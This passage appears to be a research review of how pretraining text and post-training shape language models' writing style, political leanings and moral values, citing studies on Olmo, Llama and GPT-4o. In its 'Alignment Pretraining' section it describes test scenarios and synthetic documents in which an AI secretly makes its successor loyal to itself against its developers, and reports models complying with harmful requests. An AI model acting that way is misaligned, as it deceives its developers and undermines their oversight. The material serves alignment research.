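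The opinion category covers reviews, opinion blogs and religious sermons, so it probably contains more explicit moral judgments than any of the explanatory registers. Developers who filter it out to raise the share of educational text may also lose some common sense.

Myntti and colleagues measured only the accuracy of base models, but anyone with access to those models could count Biber's features in their output.

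### The same text continued by base and tuned models

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) counted those features in model output. They took about the first 500 words of thousands of human texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, podcast transcripts, blogs and scripts, and had six models write the next 500. They then compared each continuation with what the human author had written next.

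Two of the models were base versions of Meta's Llama 3, and two were the same models after post-training, called instruction-tuned or tuned models. The other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, which are publicly available only in tuned form. The team asked the tuned models to match the passage's style, tone and diction, and gave the base models only the passage. In this table, 100% means the model used a feature as often as the human authors did.

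| Feature | Human uses per 1,000 words | Llama 3 70B, base | Llama 3 70B, tuned | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominalisations | 14.6 | 91% | 151% | 214% |
| Present participial clauses | 1.7 | 102% | 261% | 527% |
| Adjectives before a noun | 43.8 | 83% | 104% | 150% |
| First-person pronouns | 35.3 | 127% | 108% | 62% |
| Second-person pronouns | 15.7 | 110% | 81% | 52% |
| Contractions | 18.1 | 129% | 139% | 60% |
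| "Should", "must" and "ought" | 1.3 | 137% | 54% | 78% |
| Verbs of saying, such as "assert" | 6.8 | 112% | 67% | 63% |
| Passives that don't name who acted | 7.8 | 98% | 89% | 53% |

A present participial clause adds an action with an "-ing" verb, as in GPT-4o's sentence "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows."

In Llama 3, the noun-heavy style appears only after post-training. The base model used about 13 nominalisations per 1,000 words, slightly fewer than people do, and the tuned version used about 22. The increase is nearly the same in the smaller Llama 3 model. Reinhart and colleagues conclude that the choice of pretraining text can't fully explain the style, and that the preferences developers train into a model, on purpose or not, play a central role.

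The evidence is weaker for the impersonal side of the style. Tuned Llama used fewer personal pronouns than base Llama, but it still used "I" and "we" slightly more often than the human authors, and it used more contractions. Only the GPT-4o models produced clearly impersonal text, and they have no public base version for comparison. So post-training made Llama's prose denser without making it sound much like an encyclopedia.

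Two of the smaller rows relate to moral language. Post-training cut Llama's use of "should", "must" and "ought" by about 60%, which could mean fewer moral instructions. But these words are rare, and many uses aren't moral ("it must be raining"). GPT-4o Mini used them slightly more than people do. Verbs of saying also became less common, though an encyclopedia needs them to attribute views. Much of that drop may come from news reports and fictional dialogue, where "said" is common, so it is only weak evidence that the tuned models were not copying Wikipedia's way of reporting opinions.

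Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar test on 16 models, using British English texts and Biber's six dimensions. The human texts also shifted in style, becoming more informational on average in their second halves, so the team divided each model's average shift by the standard error of the difference between the two halves.

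Most models shifted the text towards the informational end of the first dimension. Nearly all were too explicit on the dimension that includes nominalisations, many by a wide margin. The 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 matched human style most closely. Its overall shift was about as large as the ordinary drift between two halves of a human text. OpenAI's older base model davinci-002 also did well. The tuned Llama 3.1 was further from human style, though its complete breakdown on some texts exaggerates the gap.

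Milička and colleagues also changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. When GPT-3.5 Turbo received ChatGPT's long system prompt instead of a short request to continue the text, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with the short prompt. The long prompt didn't ask for a continuation, so the team put that request after the passage, which may also have affected the style. Even so, a large part of an assistant's tone seems to depend on cues that it is acting as an assistant.

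### When the prompt only describes the situation

People normally describe the text they want from a model rather than give it 500 words to imitate. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven tuned models with descriptions like these. For a conversation, the prompt gave details such as the speakers' ages, occupations and topics, but no sample of their speech. The other registers were introductions to academic papers, wikiHow instructions, short stories and BBC news.

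The team summarised all 67 features in a single distance between a model's texts and human texts. The distance is zero only if the two collections have the same distribution of features, including how the features combine. In all five registers, every model's texts were further from the human texts than one human sample was from another. The distance was much larger for conversation than for wikiHow instructions. Including up to three human examples in the prompt reduced the distance in some cases, but usually only a little.

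In every register, the models used longer words than people did. They also used more nominalisations and participial clauses, except in short stories by Alibaba's Qwen models. Compared with human authors, the models used more ordinary nouns in conversation, stories and instructions but fewer in academic introductions, and most made those introductions more like a story. The models seem to shift towards a style between these registers, closer to a popular explainer than to a research paper.

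Nieth and colleagues tested no base models, since these tend not to follow instructions, but their results hint at the effect of post-training. Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, was instruction-tuned on about 4 million examples, and Llama 3.3, which is the same size, on more than 10 million. Apertus was closer to human style in four of the five registers. This comparison is weak because the two models also differ in their pretraining data and in several training methods.

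Their results also count against a simple link between synthetic text and an artificial style. Apertus and the Qwen models were usually the closest to human writing, although the Qwen models were trained partly on synthetic text and learned from other language models, while Apertus did neither.

### From impersonal prose to neutral answers

None of these studies measured what the texts endorse. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, measured both style and stance in writing by finished assistants. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, a question of values if not quite of morals. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to have access to GPT-4o Mini, which those participants could use as they liked.

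About half of the people with access to the model relied on it heavily. Compared with essays people wrote alone, the heavy users' essays had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives, and the share that took no side was 68.9% higher. They also drew more on statistics and expert opinion, and less on personal experience. These differences resemble those between forum posts and encyclopedia entries.

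However, the team did not randomly assign people to rely heavily on the model. People without a strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let a model write for them, and their essays might have been neutral anyway. The team also used a language model to label which side each essay took.

A second experiment avoids the first problem. The team took 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021 and had three assistants revise them using the expert feedback the students had received. The assistants cut pronouns by roughly 40% to 60%, while the students' own revisions changed each part of speech by less than 5% in most cases. Even when asked for minimal edits, the assistants removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns.

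In the examples the paper prints, the revised essays became more favourable to self-driving cars, not neutral. The revised essays also contained more emotional words, both positive and negative. An assistant can therefore remove "I" from an argument and still strengthen its conclusion, so researchers can't infer moral neutrality from impersonal prose.

### How much educational weighting could explain

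These results count against the idea that the familiar explanatory tone comes mainly from educational pretraining text. If such text had given Llama 3 a tendency strong enough to override its prompt, the base model should have overused nominalisations as well. GPT-4o's style also differs from that of textbooks and encyclopedias, which use the passive freely, because GPT-4o uses it about half as often as people do.

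But the register-inference calculation implies that the mixture weights barely matter after 500 words of a podcast transcript, so a base model could do well on this test even if it writes like a textbook after every neutral prompt. Nieth and colleagues make the related point that continuation mostly tests whether a model learned the register in pretraining.

Pretraining does limit what a model can write. Milička and colleagues repeated their test in Czech, which makes up a tiny part of most training data, and the best model was about as far from human style as the worst models were in English. A mixture with very little informal text might similarly leave a model unable to write informally, however it was post-trained. Pretraining text can also produce an explanatory tone without any post-training, as in phi-1.5's lesson-like reply, though a language model had written most of phi-1.5's pretraining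 text.

Pretraining and post-training could also work together. Post-training may train a model to favour one of the registers it can already produce, and a model pretrained on a lot of clear explanation might learn to favour that register faster or more strongly. Base Llama's normal rate of nominalisations is compatible with this, because the preference would appear only with post-training.

Models with undisclosed training data can't show whether educational text in pretraining causes an explanatory tone. Base and tuned Llama 3 share the same pretraining text, so differences between them come from post-training or from the different prompts. Comparing them can't show the effect of less educational text, because there is no second Llama 3 pretrained on less of it. Llama differs from Qwen and GPT-4o in pretraining text, post-training and much else, so comparing it with them can't isolate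 the effect of educational text either. Nieth and colleagues could find only "public online data" as a description of Llama's pretraining text, and no description for Google's Gemma models, so outsiders can't calculate how much of that text was educational.

The pretraining data of newer base models includes text written by AI assistants, which makes the two sources of tone even harder to separate. Milička and colleagues consider davinci-002 the last OpenAI base model free of such text.

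A direct test would need four models. Researchers could train one base model on ordinary web text and another on educational text, then put a copy of each through identical post-training. They would give all four the same neutral prompts and count nominalisations, pronouns and moral verdicts in the responses. If the base models used 15 and 20 nominalisations per 1,000 words and both tuned models used 25, post-training would have erased the effect of educational weighting. If the tuned models used 25 and 30, the effect would have survived. Hugging Face's FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu models could serve as the base pair, so researchers could skip pretraining, the most expensive part of the experiment.

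## Political and moral content in the Olmo training data

Outsiders can read Olmo's training text and test the model at each stage of training, which is impossible with Llama or GPT-4o. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the data along with checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) lists the Olmo 3 checkpoints, which run from the end of main pretraining through mid-training to each step of post-training. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes three separate lines of post-training from one Olmo 3 base model: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that uses reinforcement learning without example answers.

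Ai2 selects mid-training text more strictly than the main pretraining text, so comparing the two gives some idea of how selecting for quality changes political and moral content. However, none of the Olmo studies below includes a second model trained on less educational text.

### A million documents sorted by leaning

The main pretraining data for Olmo 2 fills 22.4 terabytes, too much to label in full, so Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025) drew random samples for *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They used reservoir sampling, which keeps the first N documents and then gives each later document an N ÷ i chance of replacing one of them, where i is the document's position in the data. This makes every document equally likely to end up in the sample. They left out code and non-English text.

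Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. "Neutral" covers both non-political documents and political ones with no clear leaning. In a later version of the paper, the prompt includes questions about partisan wording (such as "death tax" or "estate tax"), the positions a document takes, and what it emphasises or leaves out. The prompt defines left and right by the two main American parties.

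| Olmo 2 training data | Documents | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left ÷ right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 299,915 | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Mid-training | 200,000 | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| Post-training: example conversations | 193,447 | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| Post-training: preference pairs | 313,609 | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

The mix of political leanings changed little between the two pretraining stages. The share of left-leaning documents rose by about one percentage point, and the share of right-leaning ones barely changed. Among documents with a leaning, the left-leaning share rose from 73% to 76%. Mid-training used a tenth of the pretraining computation, so it raised the left-leaning share of all documents across both stages by roughly a tenth of a point.

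A one-point difference in samples this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could come from labelling errors. Llama's F1 score on news articles that people had labelled was 71%. Two newer models the team tested on the same articles identified only about half of the left-leaning ones and about 70% of the right-leaning ones, and labelled about a tenth of the neutral ones as left- or right-leaning. The true imbalance could therefore be larger than the table shows, and a slightly different error rate in mid-training text could produce a one-point shift by itself.

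The Olmo 3 data changed in the opposite direction. In their 2026 revision, Ceron and colleagues report that left-leaning documents fell from 3.84% of the main data to 3.06% of the mid-training data, and right-leaning ones from 2.17% to 1.85%. A likely reason is that Olmo 3's mid-training data includes example instructions and written-out reasoning, which are rarely political. The main data for Olmo 3 also already favours high-scoring documents by repeating them, so the two stages may differ less in quality. The revision used different classifiers, so its percentages aren't comparable with those for Olmo 2, but the direction of change within each family is still informative. That direction differs between the two families, so stricter selection doesn't reliably move training text to the left.

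### Newspapers on the left, blogs on the right

Selection did change where each side's documents came from. The table gives the share of Olmo 2's leaning documents from each type of source, counting only the 25 largest sources.

| Type of source | Left-leaning, main | Left-leaning, mid-training | Right-leaning, main | Right-leaning, mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known news outlets | 11% | 14% | 7% | 1% |
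| Blogs | 12% | 7% | 17% | 21% |

Multiplying these shares by the number of documents gives the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents. Among news articles, the ratio rises from about 4 to 1 in the main data to about 40 to 1 in the mid-training data, though the second figure is rough because it depends on a rounded 1%. Among blog posts, the ratio falls from about 2 to 1 to nearly even.

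*The Guardian* and HuffPost are the largest left-leaning news sources. The main data has some right-leaning articles from *National Review* and *The Telegraph*, but the right-leaning mid-training text is almost entirely blog posts, plus pages from sites such as the Institute for Creation Research and Conservapedia. Wikipedia appears among the left-leaning mid-training sources. Some of its articles may lean left despite its neutrality rule, or the classifier may label ordinary coverage of civil rights or climate science as left-leaning because its prompt counts the choice of issues as evidence.

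By the Bayesian account, a model could learn to associate polished, impersonal prose with left-leaning positions and informal prose with right-leaning ones. It might then answer the same question differently depending on whether the question is phrased like a newspaper article or a blog post. The Olmo studies don't test whether this happens.

The leanings extend to moral questions outside party politics. Ceron and colleagues had GPT-5 summarise the largest clusters of documents, one of which concerned animals and food. In that cluster, right-leaning documents emphasised personal responsibility, stewardship and market-based conservation, while left-leaning ones emphasised suffering, ecological damage and plant-based diets. A model that continues a question about eating meat in the style of one political side will probably express that side's moral view too.

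### Do the models lean the same way as their data?

To compare documents with model behaviour, Ceron and colleagues had a language model label whether each document supported or opposed eight kinds of policy. They then calculated a stance for each dataset:

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

In the main Olmo 2 data, 1,513 documents support more environmental protection and 376 oppose it. The difference divided by the total is 1,137 ÷ 1,889, or 0.60. The other figures below are calculated the same way from the counts in the revised paper.

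| Policy | Usual position on the left | Main pretraining | Mid-training | Example conversations | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | Support | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Minority and gender rights | Support | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Larger welfare state | Support | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Open foreign policy | Support | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
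| Law and order | Oppose | −0.15 | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.22 |
| Limits on migration | Oppose | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.67 | −0.36 |
| Free markets | Oppose | −0.52 | −0.41 | −0.42 | −0.55 |
| Spending restraint | Oppose | −0.56 | −0.40 | −0.53 | −0.78 |

Mid-training text is further left than the main data on four issues and further right on the other four. Support for a larger welfare state, for example, drops by 0.22. The overall shift to the left is small because these larger shifts partly cancel out.

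The team then asked the models about statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. Olmo 2's answers favoured the left-leaning position on most issues and were close to neutral on law and order. The base model leaned the same way as the finished assistant but usually less strongly, which the team attributes to the base model's less consistent answers. Across the eight issues, the models' stances correlated with those in the datasets at 0.90 on average. For Olmo 3, the correlations in the revised paper are 0.91 to 0.96. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the models probably acquire their political leanings in pretraining.

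The correlations are weaker evidence for that than they look. In the table, the main pretraining data and the preference pairs correlate with each other at 0.99, so a model that matches one will match the other. The revised paper also compares the Olmo 3 pretraining data with The Pile and RefinedWeb, two datasets used for other developers' models, and every correlation is at least 0.93. Olmo's answers would probably correlate about as strongly with text it wasn't trained on as with its own training data. The team also worded four of the eight policies so that the left supports them and four so that the left opposes them, and any two sources that lean left on all eight will correlate strongly.

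The base model's own answers are better evidence. It favoured left-leaning positions before any post-training, so post-training can't have been the only cause.

### Tracing the phrases in moral answers

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of individual moral answers. They gave 75 moral scenarios in English to an Olmo 2 assistant with 32 billion parameters and asked it to reason about whether an action was permissible. They then ran its answers through OLMoTrace, which finds phrases that also appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents containing them.

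A language model sorted the matching documents by type. More than 40% were educational and explanatory text, and about 12% were examples of moral dilemmas, but the assistant's reasoning was closest in meaning to the dilemmas. Most cosine similarity scores were between 0.1 and 0.3, out of a maximum of 1, so the assistant was mostly not copying whole arguments. Farid and colleagues suggest that dilemmas shape the assistant's moral orientation, while legal and rights-based text more clearly affects how it expresses its reasoning.

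If so, explanatory text can be the source of many of a model's phrases but not of its moral view. A phrase such as "causes unnecessary suffering to animals" could appear in an ethics textbook, a vegan blog and a farmer's reply to that blog. A match with the textbook shows that the phrase was in the model's training data, but not which of the three views the model learned.

The positive part of the explanation is less certain. Reasoning about a dilemma has to mention its people and events, so it will resemble other dilemmas whatever verdict it reaches. The legal sources included Ai2's own privacy policies. The team collected its results with a web scraper, which may have picked up these policies from the tracing tool's website.

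A later version of the paper traces 26,382 English responses. The page with the most matches, 10,923, is a textbook chapter on ethical decision-making in management. A debate page arguing for and against utilitarianism has 10,278, and two pages from a Christian pastor's blog have 8,159 each. Teaching material and open advocacy evidently share a lot of moral vocabulary. Farid and colleagues warn that frequent matches don't show that a site shaped the model's judgments. Correct and incorrect answers also contained matching phrases at the same rate, roughly as one would expect if the phrases had little to do with the judgments.

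### Five moral concerns in base models

A base model must be able to represent cruelty or betrayal in some form to take a moral position on them. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested for such representations in seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and in their post-trained versions. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

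The team wrote or collected about 200 short scenarios for each foundation and recorded the models' internal activity while they processed them. They represented each foundation as a direction:

direction for care = average activity on care scenarios − average activity on comparison scenarios

They then checked whether real Reddit posts that people had labelled as about care scored higher along that direction than comparison posts. All five directions worked in all seven base models, but to count as working, a direction only had to rank a labelled post above a comparison post slightly more than 55% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. They also picked the layer of each model where the separation was greatest, which inflates the results a little.

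Post-training made the representation of care easier to separate in a small Llama model but weakened the representations of all five moral foundations in a small Qwen model. Yu and colleagues describe this as selective rewiring of a structure that pretraining had already created. When they steered a model along a foundation's direction, its answers to a moral questionnaire changed accordingly, so the directions affect behaviour.

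A model can represent a moral concern without endorsing it. It needs the concept of cruelty to continue either a villain's speech or a sermon. The study also included no Olmo model. The study's claim that this structure can arise from natural language alone goes beyond the evidence, since the pretraining data of Llama and Qwen isn't public and Qwen's is partly synthetic. Olmo would be a better model for that question, and researchers could repeat the measurement before and after mid-training.

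### Olmo 3's values during post-training

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* follows a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from base model to finished assistant. The test has 43,960 requests, each of which puts two values in conflict without naming them. For instance, a request for a song in a living musician's style might put artistic craft in conflict with respect for copyright. A language model rates how strongly the Olmo model's response favours each value, and the higher-rated value counts as the winner.

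The researchers turned the wins and losses into a ranking of 265 values using a Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings:

P(value A beats value B) = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Two values with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a match-up, and a value that leads by 1 has a 73% chance. Such rankings are much more predictive for some models than for others. In *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, they correctly predicted 88.1% of new match-ups for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini.

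Olmo's ranking changed most during training on example conversations for its chat version and during training on preference pairs. It changed less during training on examples of reasoning, and least during the final reinforcement learning, which rewarded checkable answers.

The base model ranked values such as "luxury" and "sexual freedom & pleasure" above safety-related ones such as "trauma responsiveness", mainly because it complied with harmful requests. Training on example conversations, which included safety data, reversed much of this. Preference training then moved the ranking back, and the finished model gave safety little priority.

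Many of these changes may come from a change in how often the model refuses requests. For some values, the test rates a refusal highest. A model that refuses to reproduce a book, for example, scores well on intellectual property rights whether it gives weight to authors' rights or just refuses many requests. An earlier summary from MATS, the research programme that supported the work, attributes most of the change during preference training to the model refusing less. Ai2 also reports that preference training made Olmo more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions framed as fiction.

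A second test used requests that rarely lead to refusals. Values associated with refusal still tended to rise and fall together, though less closely. So something broader than refusal seems to change, perhaps general caution, and the 265 values are far from 265 independent measurements.

The direction of the change can be at least partly predicted from the training data. Before preference training began, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted how it would shift the ranking, using the preference pairs and the model's internal responses to them (*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*). Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes.

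### How much of a base model's stance survives

Olmo 2's base model and assistant lean the same way on nearly every broad political issue, so the base model's stance seems to persist through post-training. But the example conversations and preference pairs used in post-training also lean left, often more strongly than the pretraining text. The assistant would therefore give much the same answers whether it kept the base model's views or learned them afresh.

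Post-training can also create a stance that the base model didn't show. *Value Drifts* (2025), which tracks Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, gives the example of a base model that was neutral on immigration and became supportive. The Olmo 2 data would favour a similar change. Its pretraining documents oppose limits on migration only mildly (−0.17), while its example conversations oppose them more strongly (−0.67), although only 104 conversations take a position.

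A model's existing habits seem to affect how easily later training changes it. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* describes an experiment that swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a set of preference pairs, so that the same data pushed Olmo towards caution instead of away from it. The swapped pairs changed the model's values more than the original pairs did. Olmo had already learned caution from its example conversations, and strengthening that was easier than undoing it. This shows that the effects of one post-training stage can resist another, but not that views from pretraining would resist in the same way.

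For educational weighting, the sizes of the stance shifts between datasets probably matter more than their directions. The stance on each issue differed by 0.05 to 0.22 between the main Olmo 2 data and the more selective mid-training data. Between the mid-training data and the example conversations used in post-training, support for a larger welfare state differed by 0.54 and support for minority rights by 0.42. If a model's answers roughly follow its data, post-training would hide most of the effect of quality selection on its politics. A base model's general leaning may well last through post-training, as may the effects of moral text that developers add on purpose. But how firmly an assistant states a view, and whether it answers at all, probably depend more on post-training.

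Ceron and colleagues suggest removing heavily politicised documents before pretraining to reduce political bias. Doing so would also be a good test of their explanation. Only about 6% of Olmo 2's main pretraining documents have a clear leaning, so removing them would lose little text. If a base model trained without them still leaned left, the cause would have to lie in the other 94%, including the encyclopedic and educational pages that the classifier labelled neutral.

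## Adding moral text to pretraining on purpose

Unlike the Olmo studies, several experiments compare models trained on nearly the same data, with or without a small amount of added moral text. The added text can greatly change a model's choices, at least in situations that resemble it. But most of it takes a moral position, which Wikipedia's rules prohibit editors from doing. The experiments therefore test whether pretraining can change a model's values, not whether upweighting educational text does.

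### One per cent of documents about AI

The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive or overpower people, from science fiction to technical research. A model might learn from this writing how AIs typically behave, and then behave the same way when told it is an AI. Microsoft's team offered a similar explanation for why Falcon-7B gave a violent answer about a self-aware AI while phi-1.5 gave a calm one. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models from scratch.

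The models have 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. One model trained on this text unchanged. For a second, the team removed most writing about AI with a keyword filter, which flagged about 9% of the web text, and filled the gap with other pages. For the remaining two, they kept the web text and added about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI chooses well in one model's set and badly in the other's. Language models wrote both sets in forms including research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries.

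The test has 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The second option is "misaligned", meaning it serves the AI's own ends against its developers' wishes. The team asked every question in eight ways, using four wordings, each with the options in both orders.

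Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions using texts about AI safety. For 2,671 of them, the team had generated matching training documents, about 2,800 of each kind per question. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The last two columns show results for the same models after post-training, with a system prompt that described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

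| Training text | Base model, matched questions | Base model, unmatched | Assistant, matched | Assistant, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Bad examples added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Good examples added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

Good examples cut the base model's misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the matched questions and from 40% to 6% on the unmatched ones. Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. Bad examples did a little harm on the matched questions and almost none on the unmatched ones.

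The starting figure of 45% is close to the 50% a model would score by answering at random, or by always picking the first option, since every question appears in both orders. The model trained on ordinary web text had the strongest bias towards one position, so its score may partly reflect inconsistent answers rather than a preference for the misaligned option. Part of the drop to 9% could then come from the model learning to answer consistently. Inconsistency can't explain all the results, though, because models given the bad examples late in training chose the misaligned option up to 74% of the time.

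### Why so little text can do so much

When a prompt describes an AI facing a hard choice, the model draws on only a tiny part of its training text. Suppose depictions of such choices make up 0.05% of the web text, and the AI behaves badly in half of them. If a developer adds good examples equal to 1% of the web text, the AI behaves well in about 98% of all such depictions. Changing a model's general register, as in the earlier calculation, takes far more text.

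By the same arithmetic, a 1% share of bad examples would push misaligned choices to about 98%, but the actual figure was 51%, so the models were not simply reproducing the proportions in their training text. The model with bad examples also improved sharply early in mid-training, although the share of bad examples stayed the same. Tice and colleagues could not explain this.

If narrow subjects are this sensitive, an educational filter might change a model's stance on one of them without adding any moral text, though nobody has tested this. Suppose most of a crawl's discussion of farm animals is in forum threads, but the filter keeps mainly lessons written by animal charities. The charities' view could then dominate the training text on the subject, even though the mixture as a whole barely changed.

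### The same post-training, different assistants

To test whether the differences would last, the team gave all four models identical post-training, using about 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs from Olmo 3's data. Afterward, the assistant trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, while the one trained with good examples chose it 9% of the time. Further training on about 730 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions left the assistants' scores roughly unchanged.

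The assistant whose pretraining included bad examples throughout scored 21%, better than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues compare this with the finding that some 4chan text in pretraining made toxicity easier to correct later.

Two other models help put the 25-point gap in perspective. With the same system prompt, Ai2's 7-billion-parameter assistants scored 8% (Olmo 2) and 13% (Olmo 3) without training on any of these documents. Both differ from Tice and colleagues' models in many ways, and Olmo 3 trained on roughly ten times as much text, but their scores suggest that ordinary improvements in training could achieve much of what the good examples did.

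The good examples also did not prevent one kind of later damage. When the team trained the assistants further on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all four began giving bad answers on unrelated subjects too.

### Adding the documents late

In two other versions, the team added the documents only during mid-training, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end, where they made up half the text. Both late versions used about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents, less than a tenth of the amount used in the versions that included them throughout training. The table shows misaligned choices on the matched questions.

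| When the documents appeared | Good examples, base model | Good examples, assistant | Bad examples, base model | Bad examples, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Mid-training only | 6.0% | 13.8% | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| Final billion tokens only | 0.9% | 9.4% | 73.5% | 42.6% |

In the base models, later documents had a larger effect in both directions, although there were far fewer of them. A base model's answers evidently depend on the text it was trained on last, not just on the average of all its training text. The books and textbooks in Comma's cool-down may therefore have influenced its default style more than their small share of the training run would suggest.

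After post-training, adding good examples only in the final billion tokens worked as well as adding them throughout, so a developer can try this on an existing base model. Generating a billion tokens of documents cost Tice and colleagues about $500, while each full training run cost about $35,000. The two versions with late examples also lost slightly less general ability. Both averaged 47% over seven benchmarks, compared with 45% for the version with good examples throughout and 49% for the ordinary assistant.

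### How close the test is to the training text

A model that has read 2,800 stories about nearly the same dilemma might pass the test without having learned anything general. Tice and colleagues respond that good examples helped just as much on the unmatched questions, which is good evidence that the model didn't just memorise particular scenarios. But the two sets of questions have the same author, the same format and nearly the same list of risks, so even the unmatched questions are close to the training text.

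The other common objection is that a model's choice between two letters is weak evidence of what it would do or write. Tice and colleagues agree that the test is simple, but reply that models of this size can't manage long tasks with tools, and that they preferred comparing many training mixtures to training one more capable model. To check the test, they gave it to GPT-5.2, which chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when asked to be helpful and harmless, and 99% when asked to answer as a misaligned AI. The models they had trained on harmful advice also got worse scores, as expected.

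These checks show that the questions have clear intended answers and that the test detects at least one kind of bad behaviour. The GPT-5.2 result also shows how easily a model can get whichever score it is prompted to produce. A low score might therefore mean that a model has learned which answer people want from an AI, which is not quite the same as having good values.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a more demanding test. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the good documents, a second on the same amount of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three copies then went through reasoning training with no safety examples. On Tice and colleagues' questions, they still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps.

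The pattern did not hold on tests that were less like the documents. On all but two of the conversation tests, the models trained on good and bad documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On one test of concern for human wellbeing, training on the bad documents produced better results than training on the good ones. When the models acted on their own in longer tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on stories about AI misbehaviour may make the issue more salient to a model, however the stories end. If so, the subject of the added text can matter more than its moral, and the 36-point drop in the original study is a poor predictor of how a reasoning model would behave in everyday use.

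### Rewriting harmful pages as lessons

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea behind WRAP to harmful web pages. A language model rewrote these pages as explanations, conversations and classroom lectures that point out what is wrong or dangerous. One page showed a souvenir postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a short factual caption. In the rewrite, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains that it shows racist violence and that everyone deserves kindness. This both changes the register and adds a moral verdict.

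The team turned the most harmful pages into two further kinds of text. The first consists of dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses a harmful request and explains why. The second, called moral education data, consists of articles that a language model wrote from those dialogues to teach the same lesson.

They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. All the models received safety training and then further training on school maths, which tends to weaken the safety training.

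| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education articles | 23.0% |

Changing the text alone reduced the rate from 38.8% to 23.0%. The paper's headline figure is lower, at about 8%, because it also reflects the use of warning tags in the training text and a way of generating replies that steers away from them. Before the maths training, the rates were much closer, at 1.6% for the original text and 0.7% for the altered text.

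Moral education brought a smaller gain than refusal dialogues in Maini and colleagues' results, although they describe it as bringing the largest. Their chart shows a gain of 2 points from moral education, and the final rate of 20.0% given in their text would make it 5, compared with 8.5 from refusal dialogues. Since the moral education articles came last and repeated the dialogues' message, they may have had little left to add. Because of this order, we can't tell how the articles would have done alone.

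The study's baseline may be its most informative part for educational weighting, because the original text was already heavily educational. It combined FineWeb-Edu with maths, programming questions and Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic textbooks and similar text. The base model trained on it still complied with 44.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 28.8% for the one trained on the altered text. Educational text didn't teach the model to avoid harmful requests, but without a matching model trained on ordinary web pages, the study can't show whether it helped a little, made no difference or did harm.

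### Moral comments from the first token

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) inserted comments into about 10% of its web pages without changing the original text. A language model wrote each comment in the first person, as an assistant reacting to the text above it, and cited articles from a constitution of values. About half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added about half a per cent to the training text.

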